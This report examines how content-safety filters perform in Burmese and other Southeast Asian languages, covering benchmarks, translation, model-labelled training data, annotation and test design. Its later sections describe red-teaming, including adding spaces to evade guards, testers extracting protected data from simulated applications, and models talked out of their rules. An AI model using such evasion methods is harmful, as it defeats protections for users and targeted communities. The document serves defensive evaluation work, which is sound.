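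In February 2026, Tasawong and colleagues released SEA-Guard, a family of guard models trained on machine-generated examples about Southeast Asian cultures. They compared it with earlier guards, including Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. All scores in the table are for Burmese, and the first three columns cover the general prompts.

| Guard model | AUPRC | Recall | False positive rate | Recall, native-written prompts | AUPRC, replies |
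|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 85.7 | 57% | 11% | 48% | 77.2 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B | 88.7 | 76% | 22% | 69% | 88.9 |
| SEA-Guard-12B | 92.1 | 85% | 29% | 85% | 89.2 |

SEA-Guard's AUPRC on general prompts is 3.8 points lower in Burmese than in English, less than half of Llama Guard 3's gap. Some of its higher recall comes from flagging more prompts overall, including 29 percent of the safe ones, but its higher AUPRC shows that it also ranks harmful prompts above safe ones more reliably. It over-blocks about as much in English, where its false positive rate is 30 percent. On the native-written Burmese prompts, it flagged only 2 percent of the safe ones, so its false positive rate depends heavily on the kind of text.

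SEA-Guard and Qwen3Guard are practically tied on replies. Qwen3Guard is a general multilingual model rather than one built for Southeast Asia, so specialised training isn't the only way to improve on Llama Guard 3.

SEA-Guard's lead warrants some caution. The same group built both the model and the test, and both concentrate on cultural topics in the same seven countries. When native speakers checked a sample of the training data, most of the poor-quality examples were in Burmese, some of them mislabeled. The model still did well on Burmese prompts, so it evidently tolerated some bad examples.

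SEA-Guard was also less affected than its rivals when Tasawong and colleagues inserted extra spaces into harmful text, which keeps the meaning intact but changes how a tokenizer splits the text. All the guards' harmfulness scores fell, but Qwen3Guard's kept falling as the researchers added more spaces, while SEA-Guard's stayed fairly high. The researchers did not report separate results for Burmese, or test Zawgyi or romanised text.

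Other developers advertise wide language coverage. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* reports that the guard PolyGuard covers 17 languages and Qwen3Guard covers 119, and that much of the multilingual data was machine-translated from English. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a guard for 46 languages that also relies on translation. Its developers held back up to 70 percent of the examples in the languages with the fewest resources to measure how well the guard generalises to languages it has barely trained on. Like Meta's coverage figure, these language counts don't measure a guard's accuracy in Burmese.

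A guard's multilingual score can also depend heavily on the choice of test. *SingGuard* (2026), which presents another guard, compared results on two multilingual sets of prompts. Llama Guard 3 caught 58 percent of the harmful prompts in PolyGuardPrompts but only 29 percent in RTP-LX, which includes subtler harm such as microaggressions. About 95 percent of what it flagged was harmful on both sets, so its main fault was missing harmful prompts. In one of its settings, Qwen3Guard had an F1 score of 84 on PolyGuardPrompts and 52 on RTP-LX, though SingGuard's own best model reached 89 on RTP-LX. None of these figures is specific to Burmese.

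### What the Burmese tests leave out

SEA-SafeguardBench covers hate and other harms but doesn't give separate Burmese scores for each category. A guard that catches 85 percent of harmful Burmese prompts overall might therefore do much better or worse on incitement against the Rohingya.

A test in *BURMESE-SAN* (Aung, Montalan and colleagues, 2026), a set of Burmese tests for language models, comes closer to the problem Facebook faced. It includes 200 hateful and 200 clean texts originally written in Burmese. The researchers kept misspellings, including deliberate ones meant to avoid detection, and sentences that mix Burmese with English. Native speakers checked the existing labels and agreed with 99.25 percent of them.

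That agreement is much higher than for the cultural prompts in SEA-SafeguardBench, largely because the two tests use different material. Aung and colleagues removed sentences with ambiguous expressions that could obscure the right label, and asked the checkers to keep the original labels where possible. The set is a good test of recognisable hate speech in realistic spelling, but it is less suited to testing statements that depend on context, such as Min Aung Hlaing's denial that Myanmar has a Rohingya race.

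Across all seven tasks in *BURMESE-SAN*, newer models and models with extra training on Southeast Asian languages did substantially better, while size alone mattered less. This suggests that filters built on current models could improve on the 2025 scores above, although Llama Guard 4 did worse in Burmese than Llama Guard 3.

### The filter and the model behind it

When a filter misses a harmful prompt, the language model may still refuse it or answer safely. Tasawong and colleagues tested this separately by giving the benchmark's prompts to ten language models without a filter. On the general prompts, 98.9 percent of GPT-4.1's replies were safe in English and 98.4 percent in the Southeast Asian languages. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 90.9 and 83.6 percent. The Southeast Asian figures are averages over the region's languages, and much newer models have since replaced those tested.

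Results were worse on the prompts that local annotators wrote. GPT-4.1 replied safely 86.7 percent of the time in English and 81.8 percent in the regional languages. Half of these prompts are harmless. If all the unsafe replies came from the harmful half, GPT-4.1 replied unsafely to about 36 percent of the harmful prompts in the regional languages.

The filters' errors affect these figures too, because the researchers used filters to decide which replies were safe. Llama Guard 3 classified the replies to the general prompts in every language. On the benchmark's own labelled replies, it missed 27 percent of harmful ones in English and 56 percent in Burmese, so using it probably makes models look safer in Burmese than they are.

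For the cultural prompts, a version of PolyGuard judged the English replies and Gemma 3 27B judged the replies in other languages. On the general subset, that version of PolyGuard wrongly flagged 34 percent of the safe English replies, and Gemma 3 wrongly flagged 46 percent of the safe Burmese ones. Some of the apparent difference between languages may therefore come from using different judges. Human judgements of a sample of Burmese replies would settle this, but the study doesn't report any.

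Tasawong and colleagues also tested a model combined with a filter. With no filter, 91.5 percent of Gemma 3 27B's replies were safe. Blocking every prompt that Llama Guard 3 flagged raised this to 96.8 percent. Blocking exactly the prompts that people had labeled harmful, as a perfect filter would, raised it to only 97.4 percent, because some prompts that were not harmful still led to unsafe replies.

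Blocking also reduced the share of prompts the model answered, from 79 to 55 percent with the perfect filter. Much of that drop is intended, since the filter blocks only harmful prompts, but a model can sometimes answer a harmful prompt helpfully and safely.

The researchers therefore tried letting flagged prompts through with a warning to the model, then having harmful replies rewritten. With perfect labels, 99.7 percent of replies were safe and the model answered 69 percent of prompts. When Llama Guard 3 replaced the labels, 95.2 percent of replies were safe. This method depends on recognising harmful replies, the task on which Llama Guard 3's performance fell most when the text was in Burmese.

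## What can replace expert annotation?

Language models can do much of the labelling once a small panel of native speakers has tested them, but nothing yet replaces native speakers completely. A small collection of real local text can also be more useful than a far larger set of English examples. Burmese needs more human checking than better-supported languages. In the largest set of model-generated safety data that includes Burmese, roughly a third or more of the Burmese examples appear to have been poor.

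### Translating into English first

The simplest substitute for expert annotation is to machine-translate each post or prompt into English and run an English filter on the translation. This requires no Burmese labels, but translation errors can cause the filter to misclassify the text.

In 2018, Stecklow found a Burmese call to kill every "kalar". Facebook's own translation tool turned it into a harmless sentence about a rainbow, in English fluent enough that a reader with no Burmese would not have suspected a threat. Facebook switched off the Burmese feature on 28 August, about two weeks after the Reuters report, according to The Fiji Times.

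In January 2020 the tool made the opposite mistake and translated the name of China's leader, Xi Jinping, as "Mr Shithole". Facebook said that its Burmese data lacked the name and that the system had guessed. Tempo reports that similar words beginning with "xi" or "shi" produced the same result. Global Voices' *Facebook apologizes for translating Chinese leader Xi Jinping's name as Mr Shithole* (2020) reports that Google Translate got the name right and that Facebook took more than 24 hours to fix the error.

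An English filter working from these translations would have allowed a call for mass killing and might have blocked news of a state visit. Facebook told Reuters that it used a different system to detect hate speech, so the rainbow mistranslation doesn't explain why the call for killing stayed up.

Burmese translation has probably improved a lot since then, but FLORES+, the test set usually used to measure it, contained poor Burmese translations. Earlier scores therefore compared software output with bad references. Aung and colleagues had native speakers redo the Burmese side. The new version has 850 test items in each direction and measures overall quality. A system could score well on it and still fail to convey slurs and threats, which are rare in ordinary text.

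Translation systems may lose toxic words and slang more often than other words. Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025) report in *Lost in Localization* that most standard translation models either tone down toxic text, because of built-in safety filters, or mistranslate regional slang.

Translating text before classifying it often works. *Translate, then Detect* (2025) compared this approach with classifiers that worked in the original language but had not been trained on data like the test data. Translation did better in 13 of 16 languages. The gain was larger where the translation was better and the language had more resources, so Burmese should benefit less than most. In six of seven low-resource comparisons, an ordinary classifier also classified the translated text better than a language model did.

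The scores on the general prompts in SEA-SafeguardBench give a rough idea of how good translation has to be to help a filter. Suppose some translations lose the harm entirely and the filter judges the rest as well as the English originals. Llama Guard 3 caught 79 percent of harmful prompts in English and 57 percent in Burmese, so translating first would catch more than judging the Burmese directly, unless translation lost the harm in more than about 28 percent of the harmful prompts. For SEA-Guard-12B, which caught about 96 percent in English and 85 percent in Burmese, the limit is only 11 percent. Translation is therefore most useful to developers whose filter is weak in Burmese.

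No translation can supply missing local knowledge. Llama Guard 3 misjudged the prompts about monks and alms in English too.

### Training on translated English data

A developer can also translate the training data instead of the users' messages. The labels come from the English originals, and the finished guard works directly in the local language. Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) built a guard mostly this way in *PolyGuard*. Its training set has 1.91 million samples in 17 languages, including Thai but not Burmese. Of those samples, 1.47 million are machine translations of one English dataset, and most of the rest are real conversations between people and chatbots.

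Three people checked 50 samples in each language other than English and rated the translations 81 out of 100 on average. The majority label for a translation nearly always matched the label for its English original, with an agreement of 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, so translation preserved the harm well in these languages. The checkers agreed with one another much less about what counted as harmful, at 0.46.

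PolyGuard had an F1 of 87 on its own multilingual test, compared with 68 for Llama Guard 3, but that advantage disappeared in Burmese on the general prompts in SEA-SafeguardBench. One version of PolyGuard had an AUPRC of 92.2 in English, 87.7 in Thai and 78.4 in Burmese. A second version, trained on the same data but built on a different language model, scored 84.9 in Burmese, compared with 85.7 for Llama Guard 3.

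Adding machine-translated Burmese to such a set would be cheap, but the new examples would cover only the harms already in the English data. A guard trained on them might learn the Burmese for "steal a patient's records", but not that "ta-yote" can mean either a country or its people, or that a picture of bamboo sticks can be a threat. Even the mix of topics differed between Kumar and colleagues' sources. Non-violent crime and hate were the most common harms in the translated English data, while sexual crimes and sexual content were the most common in the real conversations.

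Translated examples can also make a filter worse. *LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter for Singapore, where people mix English, Chinese, Malay and Tamil. The developers used GPT-4o mini to translate local comments into Malay and Tamil, but left the translations out because training on them lowered the filter's scores. They suspect that GPT-4o mini removed some of the toxicity or missed the context. PolyGuard's developers, by contrast, found no consistent benefit from discarding poor translations. Slang-filled comments are harder to translate than standard English prompts, which may explain the difference.

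### Relying on a large multilingual model

A general language model has learned from text in many languages, so a developer can ask it whether a Burmese prompt is harmful. The developer can also tell it to consider local norms, as Tasawong and colleagues did with three models on the cultural part of SEA-SafeguardBench. The table gives AUPRC for the Southeast Asian languages.

| Model | Prompts, no instruction | Change with instruction, prompts | Change with instruction, replies |
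|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-SEA-LION 27B | 64.7 | +7.3 | +3.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 61.2 | −2.7 | +0.9 |
| GPT-4o | 59.7 | −1.5 | +0.6 |

Regional knowledge is a plausible explanation for the difference, because instructing a model to consider Myanmar's norms does not tell it what they are.

The experiment doesn't prove it, however. Without the instruction, the extra regional training didn't help, and Gemma-SEA-LION did no better than the general model it builds on, Gemma 3 27B, which scored 65.3. The researchers didn't try the instruction on the ordinary Gemma 3, so the gain may have more to do with how Gemma models follow instructions than with regional knowledge. The figures are also averages across countries, and the Myanmar part of the test has only eight harmful prompts.

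A developer could write local norms into the model's instructions instead of relying on its training to cover them. Someone from Myanmar would have to supply the norms, but writing one page of rules takes far less work than labeling thousands of examples.

### Generating and labelling data with models

SEA-Guard's developers went further and used language models for almost every step of making the training data. Tasawong and colleagues describe the process.

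1. A program picks a country, one of 53 topics, a type of request and a target label (safe, sensitive or harmful). It favours combinations that have few examples so far.
2. A language model expands this into a detailed guideline, much like the instructions a human annotator would get. This adds variety. It also makes the next model less likely to refuse to write harmful examples.
3. Gemma-SEA-LION writes each prompt in English and in the local language. It does so for six personas, a foreigner and five locals from different generations, which gives 12 prompts per guideline.
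4. A model labels each prompt in ten separate reasoning passes. Other classifiers check the country, topic and type of request. The program discards prompts with the wrong label or country, and those that miss both the topic and the type of request.
5. Four language models write replies to the remaining prompts, and a model labels the replies in ten passes too.
6. A very simple classifier removes examples that are too easy.

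Each of the ten labelling passes ends in one of five verdicts, and each verdict has a severity between 0 and 1. The harm score is the average severity across the ten passes. A score below 0.33 means safe, above 0.66 means harmful, and anything between means sensitive.

A Burmese prompt might ask for a Facebook post urging people to buy only from Buddhist-owned shops. Some labeling passes might classify the request as support for a community and others as a call to boycott Muslims.

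| Verdict | Severity | Votes | Severity × votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Safe-sensitive | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Sensitive | 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Sensitive-harmful | 0.75 | 4 | 3 |
| Harmful | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The total is 6.75, so the score is 0.675 and the label is "harmful". If one of the two "harmful" votes had been "sensitive-harmful", the score would have been 0.65 and the label "sensitive". Averaging also hides disagreement, since five "safe" and five "harmful" votes give 0.5, the same as ten "sensitive" votes.

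Most of the benefit comes from having the model reason before it answers. On replies in the cultural part of SEA-SafeguardBench, a model that answered without reasoning had an average AUPRC of 50.1. One reasoning pass raised this to 70.6, ten passes to 72.7 and forty to 73.1. Extra passes helped somewhat more on prompts, where ten scored about three points higher than one. The ten-pass method is more than a hundred times slower than an ordinary guard, so it is suitable for labelling training data but too slow for checking live chats.

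The simple classifier in the last step is a bag-of-words model, which uses the words in a prompt but ignores their order. In machine-made data, harmful prompts are often commands and safe ones questions, so a guard could learn to treat any question as safe. To reduce this risk, the program repeatedly removes the examples whose labels the bag-of-words model predicts most confidently. This cut the set from about 1 million to 870,000 samples per language, with little effect on the guard's scores. This filtering also discourages the kind of mistake Facebook made with "kalar".

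Finally, 32 native speakers each checked 100 samples. They rated 79.5 percent as good, with correct labels and natural writing. Another 12.3 percent had correct labels but weaker writing, and 8.2 percent were poor in both respects. Most of the poor samples were in Burmese, where the models sometimes mixed in Thai and English.

The overall figure of 8.2 percent is misleading for Burmese, because only four of the 32 checkers spoke Burmese. If all the checks count equally, about 264 of the 3,200 samples were poor, and more than half of these, at least 133, were among the roughly 400 Burmese samples. That means a third or more of the Burmese samples were poor, compared with less than 5 percent of those in the other languages combined. If the sample is representative, the Burmese training set contains nearly 300,000 poor examples.

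SEA-Guard probably worked despite such noisy data partly because its base models already handled the region's languages well. The researchers also trained several other models on a smaller set of 100,000 samples, and those did not perform well.

Using a model to label data also applies one definition of harm to the whole dataset. Under SEA-Guard's labelling instructions, a prompt is harmful if it "disrespects/attacks cultural beliefs, identities, or practices". A model could use that definition to label fair criticism of nationalist monks as harmful thousands of times. This may be one reason SEA-Guard-12B is so strict about local customs. On the English versions of the cultural prompts about Myanmar, it flagged 69 percent of those that annotators had not labelled harmful, compared with 22 percent for Llama Guard 3. Annotators had labelled most of these prompts sensitive, so some operators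 may want a guard to flag them.

### Spending a few human labels well

Two projects from Singapore's government technology agency used people mainly to decide which models to trust. Chua and colleagues made RabakBench, a safety test that starts with texts in Singlish, an English-based creole mixed with Malay, Tamil and the Chinese language Hokkien. Six fluent experts and six language models labelled the same 50 texts.

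The researchers then tested whether a model could stand in for one of the experts. They set aside each of the six experts in turn and compared both that expert's labels and the model's with the labels of the other five. The model won on a text if its labels were at least as close to the group's as the expert's were. The researchers chose the three models with the best records and used their majority vote to label all 1,341 Singlish texts. Each model's agreement with the experts' consensus was between 0.68 and 0.72 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

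People also helped extend the test to Chinese, Malay and Tamil. In each language, professionals agreed on 20 translations that kept the meaning and the toxicity. GPT-4o mini, prompted with 10 to 20 of these as examples, then translated the rest. A second group of language experts rated a sample of the results.

Fifty texts are very few for choosing a labeller. If a model gets 40 of 50 right, its true accuracy could plausibly be between 67 and 89 percent. With six categories of harm, some rare, the panel may see only a handful of examples of each. The experts were most valuable for expressions that don't mean what they seem to. In Singlish, "jump down MRT track" (the MRT is Singapore's metro) commonly expresses frustration, but most of the guards tested flagged it as a serious risk of self-harm.

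LionGuard 2, the Singapore filter, used the same test to choose the same three models, which labelled its 26,207 training texts. About 20,300 of the texts are real comments from local forums. An OpenAI model turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Training a small classifier on these numbers takes under two minutes on an ordinary processor.

Tan and colleagues found that the filter's performance depended heavily on the source of its training data. Its average F1 was 80.3 when trained on authentic Singaporean comments alone and 45.3 when trained on public English safety data alone. Adding the English data to the Singaporean comments raised the score only slightly, to 81.5.

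This is encouraging for Burmese because monitors and platforms can collect thousands of local posts. But the method relies on an embedding model that represents the language well. On the RabakBench texts, LionGuard 2 had an F1 of 88 in Singlish but only 67 in Tamil. When the developers tried other embedding models, the Tamil score fell as low as 4. LionGuard 2 was never meant to cover Burmese, and its AUPRC on the general Burmese prompts was 58.3, no better than chance. Anyone copying the method for Burmese would need training data in the language and would have to test the embeddings first.

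Three labelling models that do well on Singlish may do much worse on Burmese slang, because Singlish is based on English, the language these models know best. Only a Burmese panel can test this. Finding six suitable people would be harder than paying them. If each person labelled the same 50 texts at a minute per text, the 300 judgements would cost about $90 at the $18 an hour that the SEA-SafeguardBench annotators received.

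### Can a model find its own labelling errors?

Having a model label each item several times and taking the majority label reduces random mistakes. If the model mislabels an item 30 percent of the time and each mistake is independent, the majority of nine passes will be wrong only about 10 percent of the time. But if the model doesn't recognize a word as a slur, it will probably make the same mistake in all nine passes, and the unanimous vote will make the wrong label look certain. Four human reviewers made the same kind of shared mistake about "ta-yote".

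SEA-Guard's quality checks were especially unlikely to catch mistakes in Burmese. The classifiers for country, topic and type of request examined only the English version of each prompt, and the program copied the results to the local version. A garbled Burmese prompt could therefore pass if its English version was fine. Native speakers were needed to discover how many of the poor examples were in Burmese.

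RabakBench shows how automatic checks of translation quality can fail. Chua and colleagues used an embedding model to measure how closely each translation matched the meaning of the Singlish original. Translations that human experts had approved scored 73 out of 100 in Malay but only 31 in Tamil. The Tamil translations were good, so the low score mostly reflects how poorly the embedding model compares Tamil with Singlish.

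The researchers also had each model translate its own translations back into Singlish and compared the results with the original text. On this check, GPT-4o mini scored 81 in Tamil, slightly higher than in Chinese or Malay. A high score is weak evidence of a good translation, because a model that consistently uses the wrong Tamil word can still translate it back into the right Singlish one.

Checks that don't depend on understanding the language are more trustworthy. Thai and Burmese letters have different Unicode ranges, so a short script could have found many of the Burmese examples with Thai mixed in. Labelling with models from several companies should also help, as long as they don't all misunderstand the same words. To find errors that every model shares, someone who knows the language has to read a random sample, including items on which all the models agreed. About 400 items are enough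 to estimate the error rate to within five percentage points.

### How much work is left for native speakers?

These projects needed human judgements for only a small share of their data.

| Data | Items | Items native or fluent speakers checked or labelled | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard, average language | about 112,000 | 50 | 0.04% |
| SEA-Guard, Burmese | 870,000 | about 400 | 0.05% |
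| RabakBench, Singlish | 1,341 | 50 | 3.7% |

The shares slightly understate the human work. In RabakBench, for example, people also screened the machine-written test prompts and discarded any that were nonsensical or did not fit local usage.

A share this small is reasonable when the check finds few errors. When it finds that a third of the examples are poor, as it seems to have done in Burmese, the developer needs to fix the data or use less of it. Nobody can read 870,000 samples, but one person could check a Burmese set the size of LionGuard 2's, which has 26,207 texts. At a minute per text, that would take about 11 working weeks and cost roughly $7,900 at the same hourly rate. Three people could each check every text independently for a total of under $24,000.

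It makes sense to give native speakers the work that models do worst. They can collect the slurs, rumours and coded threats that English data lacks, write down local norms, and judge the texts that models label differently. Models can label most of the explicit calls for killing, provided a random sample shows that they do so correctly.

This division of labour requires models that already work fairly well in the language, which is a problem for Myanmar's smaller languages. Translating first helps least in languages with few resources, and embeddings and model-made labels are likely to be weak there too. Tasawong and colleagues left Khmer and Lao, the national languages of Cambodia and Laos, out of SEA-Guard because they had no safety tests in those languages. Developers of a filter for Shan or Karen would probably need native speakers to write and label most of the data.

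## How should a filter be tested and a model red-teamed with few experts?

Six people who read Burmese and know Myanmar well could build a useful safety test in about 50 hours each, provided they concentrate on a few serious harms. The work has eight steps:

1. Choose the harms with local groups.
2. Write prompts in the language itself instead of translating them.
3. Have several people label each prompt.
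4. Keep every label, so that disagreements stay visible.
5. Set the filter's threshold for that language.
6. Test the filter on fresh prompts, and red-team the model behind it, which means deliberately trying to make it produce harmful output.
7. Launch the product or hold it back, following a rule written before the test.
8. Monitor it after launch.

### Choosing the harms

Singapore has tried using local experts to choose which harms to test for. In late 2024 its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, brought together 54 specialists in fields such as linguistics and sociology from nine Asian countries, not including Myanmar. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes the online workshops that prepared them. The organisers asked participants for examples of bias in English and their own languages, then had them vote on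 the main concerns in their country. Indian participants added caste, which was not on the organisers' list. Vietnamese participants said that age prejudice in their country tends to be against the young.

A workshop on Myanmar might settle on three harms: incitement against the Rohingya and other Muslims, invented stories like the one behind the Mandalay riots, and threats against people nationalists call traitors. Participants should also list what a filter must not block, such as testimony and news reports that quote slurs.

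Local groups also need some control over the test. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines who did what in joint tests by a network of government AI safety institutes. One of these tests covered AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks using other software (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026). Kenya's institute wrote new tasks about fraud and phishing, but a lead institute ran them and used its own scoring tools. Automated scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so the people best placed to notice the errors had little control over the tools.

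The records don't show whether Kenya chose this arrangement. Adan and colleagues recommend that participants get direct access to the models, lead at least part of the work and have the right to publish. Groups in Myanmar have good reason to ask for such terms because their years of warnings to Facebook had little effect.

### Writing the prompts

Translation can change what a prompt tests. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the same network translated more than 6,000 prompts for a test in ten languages. The Canadian team wrote its Cantonese prompts for Hong Kong but judged the replies by the standards of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. A prompt about the copyright of T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* became invalid because the poem's copyright has expired in Canada.

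The choice of law matters more for Burmese prompts. Tasawong and colleagues told SEA-SafeguardBench's prompt writers to count as harmful anything that encourages an act their country considers taboo "by law or culture". Under military rule, that could include a request for a protest slogan. A Burmese test needs a standard that the army can't rewrite, such as the six Rabat criteria that Human Rights Myanmar used.

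Test writers should pair each harmful prompt with a harmless one on the same subject, as in SEA-SafeguardBench. For example, the harmful prompt might ask for a post urging a town to drive out its Muslim shopkeepers, and the harmless one might ask for a news report about a town that did so.

### How many prompts are enough?

A test measures recall on a sample of prompts, so the result needs a margin of error. The Wilson interval gives a range of true values that fit the result. If a filter catches a share *p* of *n* harmful prompts, the 95 percent interval is

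(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

| Harmful prompts caught | Recall in the test | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 8 | 88% | 53–98% |
| 8 of 8 | 100% | 68–100% |
| 21 of 25 | 84% | 65–94% |
| 85 of 100 | 85% | 77–91% |
| 170 of 200 | 85% | 79–89% |
| 255 of 300 | 85% | 81–89% |

The Burmese part of SEA-SafeguardBench's cultural content generation subset has only eight harmful prompts. A filter that catches all eight could still miss three in ten harmful prompts in wider use. Going from 8 prompts to 200 narrows the confidence interval from 45 percentage points to 10, and another 100 prompts narrow it by only about 2 more points.

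A test reported in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) shows how much a modest sample can establish. Llama 3.1 8B received the same 75 harmful prompts in English and five other languages. It gave no unsafe replies in English, five in Tagalog and eight each in Swahili and Bengali. The intervals for the rate of unsafe replies are 0 to 5 percent for English, 3 to 15 percent for Tagalog and 6 to 20 percent for Swahili, so the test can't establish whether Swahili is worse than Tagalog. Across the five other languages, however, 35 of 375 replies were unsafe, which is good evidence of a gap with English.

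The intervals account only for sampling error. The smallest version of Llama Guard 3 classified those replies, and it did far worse in Burmese than in English on SEA-SafeguardBench. If it is similarly weak in Swahili, the count of eight could be quite inaccurate. The formula also assumes that the prompts are independent, so 200 variations on one template provide much less evidence than 200 prompts based on separate ideas.

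### Dividing 300 hours

Suppose the six experts have 300 hours between them, and that writing a prompt takes 10 minutes and labelling one takes 2.

| Work | Hours |
|---|---|
| Choosing the harms and writing the rules | 30 |
| Training, and discussing disputed labels | 30 |
| Writing 450 harmful prompts | 75 |
| Writing 450 harmless prompts that resemble them | 75 |
| Labelling all 900 prompts three times | 90 |

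The repeat labels are worth the extra time. With one label per prompt, the experts could produce 1,200 prompts instead of 900, but this would narrow the interval for recall by only about one percentage point, and each person's mistakes would go into the test uncorrected. If each person mislabels 10 percent of the prompts and the mistakes are independent, the majority of three people is wrong on about 3 percent.

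Of the 900 prompts, the developer could use 150 harmful and 150 harmless ones to set the threshold and keep 300 of each for the final test. With three types of harm, each type would have 100 harmful test prompts, enough to give a measured recall of 85 percent a confidence interval of 77 to 91 percent. With twelve types, each would have 25, and the interval would widen to about 65 to 94 percent.

The test should include as many harmless prompts as harmful ones because false alarms need to be measured just as precisely. If the filter flags 30 of the 300 harmless prompts, its false positive rate on such prompts is probably between 7 and 14 percent. That rate will be higher than in ordinary use because the writers made these prompts resemble harmful ones.

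### Measuring agreement

Two people who label at random will still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two annotators agree on 80 of 100 prompts. If each calls half the prompts harmful, they would agree on 50 by chance, so kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.6. If each calls only 15 prompts harmful, chance agreement is 0.15 × 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.75. The same 80 agreements give a kappa of only about 0.2.

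*IndicSafe* (2026), a safety test in South Asian languages, used kappa to check GPT-4o as a judge against eighteen bilingual annotators on a sample of 3,000 replies. Kappa averaged 0.64, rising to 0.67 with partial credit for near misses. The paper takes this as a sign that many of the differences were over borderline cases, but such a small rise suggests that those cases explain only part of the disagreement.

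Agreement may be low because the rule is unclear, in which case the annotators should rewrite it and relabel the affected prompts. Some annotators may not know a slang word or a public figure. They may also be inconsistent. Vij and colleagues found that annotators changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again.

Borderline cases are harder to label when annotators have only two choices. Annotators in Singapore's 2024 exercise disliked having to choose between "harmful" and "not harmful", and some suggested a sliding scale. A third label helps, but the one in SEA-SafeguardBench, "sensitive", covered both mild offence and disagreement among annotators. It would be clearer to let each person choose between safe, mildly offensive, harmful and unable to judge, ask for a one-line reason, and store every answer. A prompt that all six people find mildly offensive would then look different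 from one that splits them three to three.

### When the dispute is political

Suppose the panel has two Rohingya, two Bamar Buddhists and two people from other minorities. They label requests for articles arguing that the Rohingya are foreigners with no place in Myanmar. The Rohingya annotators call most of these requests harmful, and the other four call most of them legitimate history or politics. Whenever the panel splits this way, a majority vote would record the request as safe, by four to two.

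The developer can detect this by calculating agreement within and between groups of annotators. If the two Rohingya annotators have a kappa of 0.8 with each other but only 0.1 with the rest of the panel, carelessness is unlikely to explain the disagreement. More training could settle it only by teaching one side to give the other side's answer.

The developer then has to make a policy decision, preferably by applying a published standard and giving its reasons. It can also calculate the filter's recall twice, once with the majority's labels and once with the Rohingya annotators' labels. If the filter catches 90 percent of what the majority calls harmful but 60 percent of what the Rohingya annotators call harmful, it would seem effective to the average panel member but not to the people it is supposed to protect.

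The targeted group should not always decide. A Rohingya annotator might label fair criticism of the armed group ARSA as hatred, and Rohingya people disagree among themselves. Some of the men who attacked the activist Farhana Roshan were from her own community, so the panel should include Rohingya women.

High agreement can also be misleading, because kappa measures whether annotators give the same answer, and that answer may be wrong. Six Bamar annotators might all agree that denying the Rohingya's identity is harmless, just as four Facebook reviewers agreed on a mistaken verdict about "ta-yote".

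### Setting the threshold and a rule for launch

With the labels settled, the developer runs the filter on the 300 prompts reserved for the threshold. The results might look like this:

| Threshold | Harmful prompts caught (of 150) | Harmless prompts flagged (of 150) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 132 | 15 |
| 0.1 | 141 | 42 |

A threshold of 0.2 seems the best compromise here. But choosing it because it did well on these prompts makes its score on them look slightly too good, so the final test has to use the other 600.

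The developer should set the conditions for launch before seeing the results. For example, it could require the confidence interval for recall to lie entirely above 80 percent and the one for the false positive rate entirely below 15 percent. In a test with 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, the filter would then have to catch at least 254 of the harmful prompts and flag at most 32 of the harmless ones. The conditions should also include a minimum for each type of harm, since good results on threats could otherwise make up for poor ones on incitement.

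If the filter fails and the developer retrains it on the test prompts, testing it on them again won't show how it handles new ones. The local groups should therefore withhold some prompts from the developer for a second test.

### Red-teaming in the region's languages

A fixed set of prompts finds only the weaknesses its writers thought of. Red-teamers can follow up on a model's replies and find others.

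In Singapore's 2024 exercise, participants tested four models in English and in their own languages. IMDA asked them to behave like ordinary users, and they flagged 2,209 replies as biased. Annotators confirmed bias in 67.2 percent of the flagged replies in regional languages and 49.2 percent in English. IMDA takes this as a sign that safeguards are weaker outside English.

The percentages are shares of flagged replies, not of all replies, so they don't show how often the models failed. The regional-language and English results are also harder to compare because each country had its own annotator for the regional language, while staff linked to IMDA scored the English replies. Some of the difference may come from stricter scoring in English. IMDA found annotation the hardest part of the project and thought more annotators for each regional language would have helped.

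Singapore's second exercise, in January 2026, included Burmese. More than 80 people from 14 countries took part, and the University of Computer Studies, Yangon, was the partner in Myanmar. According to IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026), each partner nominated five testers, who tried to extract protected data from seven simulated applications built in English and then localised. Because everyone faced the same seven tasks and IMDA counted all attempts, the results are easier to compare than those of 2024.

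IMDA sorted the testers' methods into four groups. Average success rates were higher in the regional languages for three groups (59 against 48 percent, 53 against 22, and 47 against 46) and lower for the fourth (26 against 38). These are averages across languages, so they don't show how well the applications worked in Burmese. A method that succeeded in Vietnamese worked less well in other languages, including Malay, so developers can't assume that a fix in one language protects the others.

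A model could also respond safely to a prompt once and harmfully the next time. If it gives a harmful reply to a prompt 10 percent of the time, a tester who tries the prompt once will miss the problem 90 percent of the time, and one who tries it ten times will still miss it about 35 percent of the time. Testers should repeat important prompts, and developers shouldn't take one refusal as proof of safety.

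Someone then has to judge the replies. In the network's ten-language test, Singapore's institute ran two open models, another model judged their replies, and people in the participating institutes then checked the replies. Vij and colleagues found that people considered 85.1 percent of one model's replies acceptable and 73.7 percent of the other's. Results were usually somewhat worse outside English, and safeguards were weakest against attempts to talk a model out of its rules.

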